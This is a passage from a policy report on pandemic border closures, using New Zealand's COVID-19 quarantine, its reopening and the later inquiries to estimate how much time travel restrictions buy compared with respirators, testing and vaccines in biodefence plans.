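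More money would not have solved the shortage quickly. The hotels already had the equivalent of 5,563 full-time staff, including 1,200 military personnel, and officials rejected some sites because they could not staff them. Demand also grew as the closure succeeded. A review published by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2020) reports that weekly arrivals rose by 73 per cent between early April and mid-June 2020, and describes a system under "extreme stress". As life at home returned to normal, the agencies that had lent staff wanted them back, and the hotels wanted to return to serving tourists.

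A disease with a longer incubation period would make the shortage worse. If quarantine had to last 28 days instead of 14, the same hotels could take only half as many people.

#### What the inquiries recommended

New Zealand's royal commission published the first part of its findings in November 2024. It called the rapid creation of the border and quarantine systems "a huge achievement" but found that the country had not prepared for either, according to the national broadcaster RNZ (2024). It suggested preparing a wider range of quarantine and isolation options for the next pandemic. Home isolation for low-risk travellers, for example, would free hotel rooms for others, though Guam's experience suggests it also lets more infections through. *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the second part, published in March 2026, found the government's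 decisions considered and appropriate but its response slow in places.

In Australia, closed state borders also separated families within the country. The Australian Human Rights Commission said that the national inquiry had found a lack of fairness, compassion and proportionality in parts of the response. The *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends that governments weigh the wider health, economic and social harm of their decisions when they tighten or ease restrictions.

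The 2017 study includes none of these harms. They do not show that closure was wrong, since an epidemic would also have separated families, many of them permanently. But a government that expects to close its border for two years needs a fair way to decide who comes home first.

### Reopening while the disease persists

A country that has kept a disease out has little or no natural immunity to it. If the disease is still spreading abroad when the border opens, the country can have the epidemic it avoided. To prevent this, the country can wait for the disease to die out elsewhere, reopen only to places without the disease, or vaccinate its people first.

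New Zealand opened its border to Australia in April 2021. Officials expected this to free 1,000 to 1,300 quarantine rooms a fortnight, and travellers or officials cancelled more than 5,000 room vouchers that people no longer seemed to need. Australia then had five outbreaks, and New Zealand suspended the arrangement in July. Thousands of New Zealanders in Australia needed quarantine rooms again. Between 13 July and 7 August, the government set aside 1,523 rooms for people returning from New South Wales and released no vouchers online for anyone else. Genetic sequencing also linked the New South Wales outbreak to the Delta outbreak in Auckland that ended New Zealand's elimination strategy.

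Two places that open their borders to each other also share their risks. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the disease out for a year, the chance that both do is only 81 per cent.

Most New Zealanders were first exposed to COVID-19 after receiving a vaccine that did not exist when the border closed. By 15 December 2021, 90 per cent of those aged 12 and over had received two doses, and in February and March 2022 the government stopped requiring returning citizens to enter quarantine. Omicron then spread widely, but by late April New Zealand had recorded about 650 COVID-19 deaths. Scotland, which has a similar population, had 9,562 by November 2021. Omicron's lower severity explains part of the difference, and New Zealand's deaths continued after April.

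Reopening can be reasonable even if a vaccine does not stop transmission. If a share v of people receive a vaccine that prevents a share e of infections, R falls to R × (1 − ve). With v at 90 per cent and e at 80 per cent, an R of 3 falls to 0.84, and imported cases cause only small outbreaks. An R of 6 falls to 1.68, so an epidemic follows, and the benefit depends on how well the vaccine prevents deaths.

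Some diseases may have no vaccine. Esvelt points to HIV, for which scientists have never made an effective one. An island facing such a disease could reopen safely only if it found another way to stop infections, such as respirators and cleaner air.

### What two weeks, three months or a year could buy

Two weeks is long enough to hand out equipment that already exists. *The Four Pillars*, a biodefence plan from 2025, proposes stockpiling elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. They cost less than $50 each, last more than ten years in storage, and let through less than 1 per cent of the particles in the air. The plan aims to get them to most of the world's critical workers within 24 hours of an alarm. It estimates that 30 million, enough for the United States, would cost less than $500 million. A country that waited until those two weeks to order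 masks would have to compete with everyone else for them.

The same plan sets a research goal of enabling ordinary people to make a building much safer within two weeks, for example by turning household insulation into air filters. It describes the idea as speculative.

Tests can also be developed quickly. In January 2020 laboratories had a method for detecting the COVID-19 virus within days of the publication of its genome, but most countries took months to test at scale. Delaying a pandemic's arrival by a few weeks helps most where laboratories already have the machines, chemicals and staff for testing.

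Vaccines take much longer. Esvelt writes that scientists can design one within 24 hours of sequencing a virus, but it must then be tested, manufactured and distributed. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine 100 days after sequencing. The fastest so far was the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19, which British regulators authorised after 326 days. New Zealand began vaccinating border workers on day 406 and reached 90 per cent of the eligible population on day 704. If it had received a vaccine on day 100 and given it out at the same speed, it would have reached 90 per cent on about day 400.

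Three months would therefore be too short even to meet the 100-day vaccine goal, while a year might let a country vaccinate most of its people if that goal were met. In a well-connected country, travel restrictions alone cannot provide that much time. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, so even a 100-day delay would require restrictions that let through only about one infected traveller in a million.

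#### An example with 17 and 33 days

With the same doubling time, stopping 90 per cent of travel gains 17 days and stopping 99 per cent gains 33. Suppose that without restrictions, a country of 5 million people would have ten local infections on the day scientists sequence a new virus. With restrictions, it would reach ten infections 17 or 33 days later. The table shows how many people would have been infected by the time each defence becomes available, if nothing else slows the disease.

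| Defence | Day available | No restriction | 17-day delay | 33-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators from a stockpile | 1 | 11 | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| Improvised air filters in buildings | 14 | 70 | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| Mass testing (assumed date) | 30 | 640 | 61 | Under 10 |
| Vaccine, if the 100-day goal is met | 100 | Nearly everyone at risk | About 1 million | About 110,000 |
| First vaccinations at COVID-19 speed | 406 | Epidemic over | Epidemic over | Epidemic over |

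A 17-day delay is long enough to distribute respirators and improve buildings before the disease starts to spread. A 33-day delay is also long enough for the testing programme, but neither is long enough for a vaccine. On day 100, only 2 per cent of people in the country with the longer delay have been infected, but another three weeks of doubling would bring total infections to about 2 million while nurses were still giving the first doses.

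If the country also uses respirators, testing and reduced contact, and these make local infections double every ten days instead of five, the number infected by day 100 falls to about 10,000 with no travel restriction, 3,200 with the 17-day delay and 1,000 with the 33-day delay. Slowing local spread therefore helps more than either restriction alone, and adding either restriction reduces infections further.

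If the disease spread faster, with infections doubling every 2.5 days, the same restrictions would gain only eight and 17 days. Eight days would still be enough to hand out respirators from a warehouse, but not to improve buildings.

### Borders in plans against AI-assisted attacks

In Esvelt's "delay, detect, defend" plan, "delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them, not restricting travel. He proposes a treaty against identifying new pandemic viruses, insurance requirements for risky research, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Borders appear in the plan mainly as places to look for new diseases. He estimated that sequencing wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major air hubs might cost tens of millions.

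The "defend" part, like the proposal by Gopal and colleagues, relies on protective breathing equipment for essential workers, who Esvelt estimates make up about a tenth of the population. He also proposes cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light at wavelengths that appear not to harm people. In 2022 he thought the cheap lamps needed for this would not be available for some time, and he called for much more safety testing.

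Air cleaning has an advantage over border controls because it works before anyone knows there is a threat. In a stealth pandemic, lamps and filters installed to prevent colds and influenza would already be slowing the new disease.

*The Four Pillars* likewise relies on protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and rapid medical treatments, without travel restrictions. Scharfman and Strahle drew on both plans for their 2026 strategy against AI-assisted attacks. Its four main layers are Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat, and border control is not a layer of its own. The reasoning behind these plans is that a good respirator should work against almost any engineered disease, because the disease still has to enter the body, usually through the lungs, however it is designed.

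These plans could still use border measures to gain time, but they need a different kind of warning than island refuges do. *The Four Pillars* sets a goal of detecting a disease when it has infected about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, a month before most people would catch it. That leaves time to hand out respirators, but it would be too late to keep the disease out of most countries because about 8 million people would already have been infected. To keep the disease out, an island needs the warning while only a few dozen infected people have travelled.

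An island that ranks well as a refuge also needs to prepare. A 2017 briefing for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC), by the same team as the cost-benefit study, recommended that the government create legal powers to close the border within hours, plan how to isolate port workers, and practise both. It also recommended that the main political parties agree on the plan in advance, so that arguments between them would not delay a closure. In 2026 the PHCC also called for a pandemic agreement with Australia. Such an agreement could let the two countries share supplies, but the failure of their 2021 travel arrangement is a reason to keep supply sharing separate from free travel.

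### What each camp would buy first

People who think travel restrictions only buy time would put most of their money into using that time, starting with testing, contact tracing and hospital staff. These also help when a restriction starts too late, and against ordinary diseases between pandemics. Cooper and colleagues favoured reducing local transmission and controlling outbreaks at the source, and Think Global Health describes border measures as "a supplement to strong domestic public health interventions".

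Supporters of island closure would first buy the ability to close quickly and stay closed, which requires legal powers, quarantine buildings away from cities, trained staff, isolated quarters for freight crews, and stores of fuel and medicines. Much of this spending would be wasted if no severe pandemic came, but an island cannot make these preparations in the week after an alarm. The case for the spending is strongest in places like New Zealand, where arrivals are few enough to quarantine. In a country with a busy land border, the same money would buy much less protection.

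People who expect a deliberate attack to get past borders would start with respirators and sequencing. Kaelber focuses on known viruses, which favours vaccines and drugs that governments can develop and stockpile in advance, but Esvelt warns that a skilled attacker could design a pathogen to evade any publicly known medicine.

Respirators for essential workers are useful to all three camps. At $50 each, respirators for a tenth of New Zealand's people would cost about $25 million, less than the country spent on a month of quarantine in 2021. They would protect quarantine and port staff during a closure, and hospital and food workers if the closure failed or the disease had already entered the country when it was detected.
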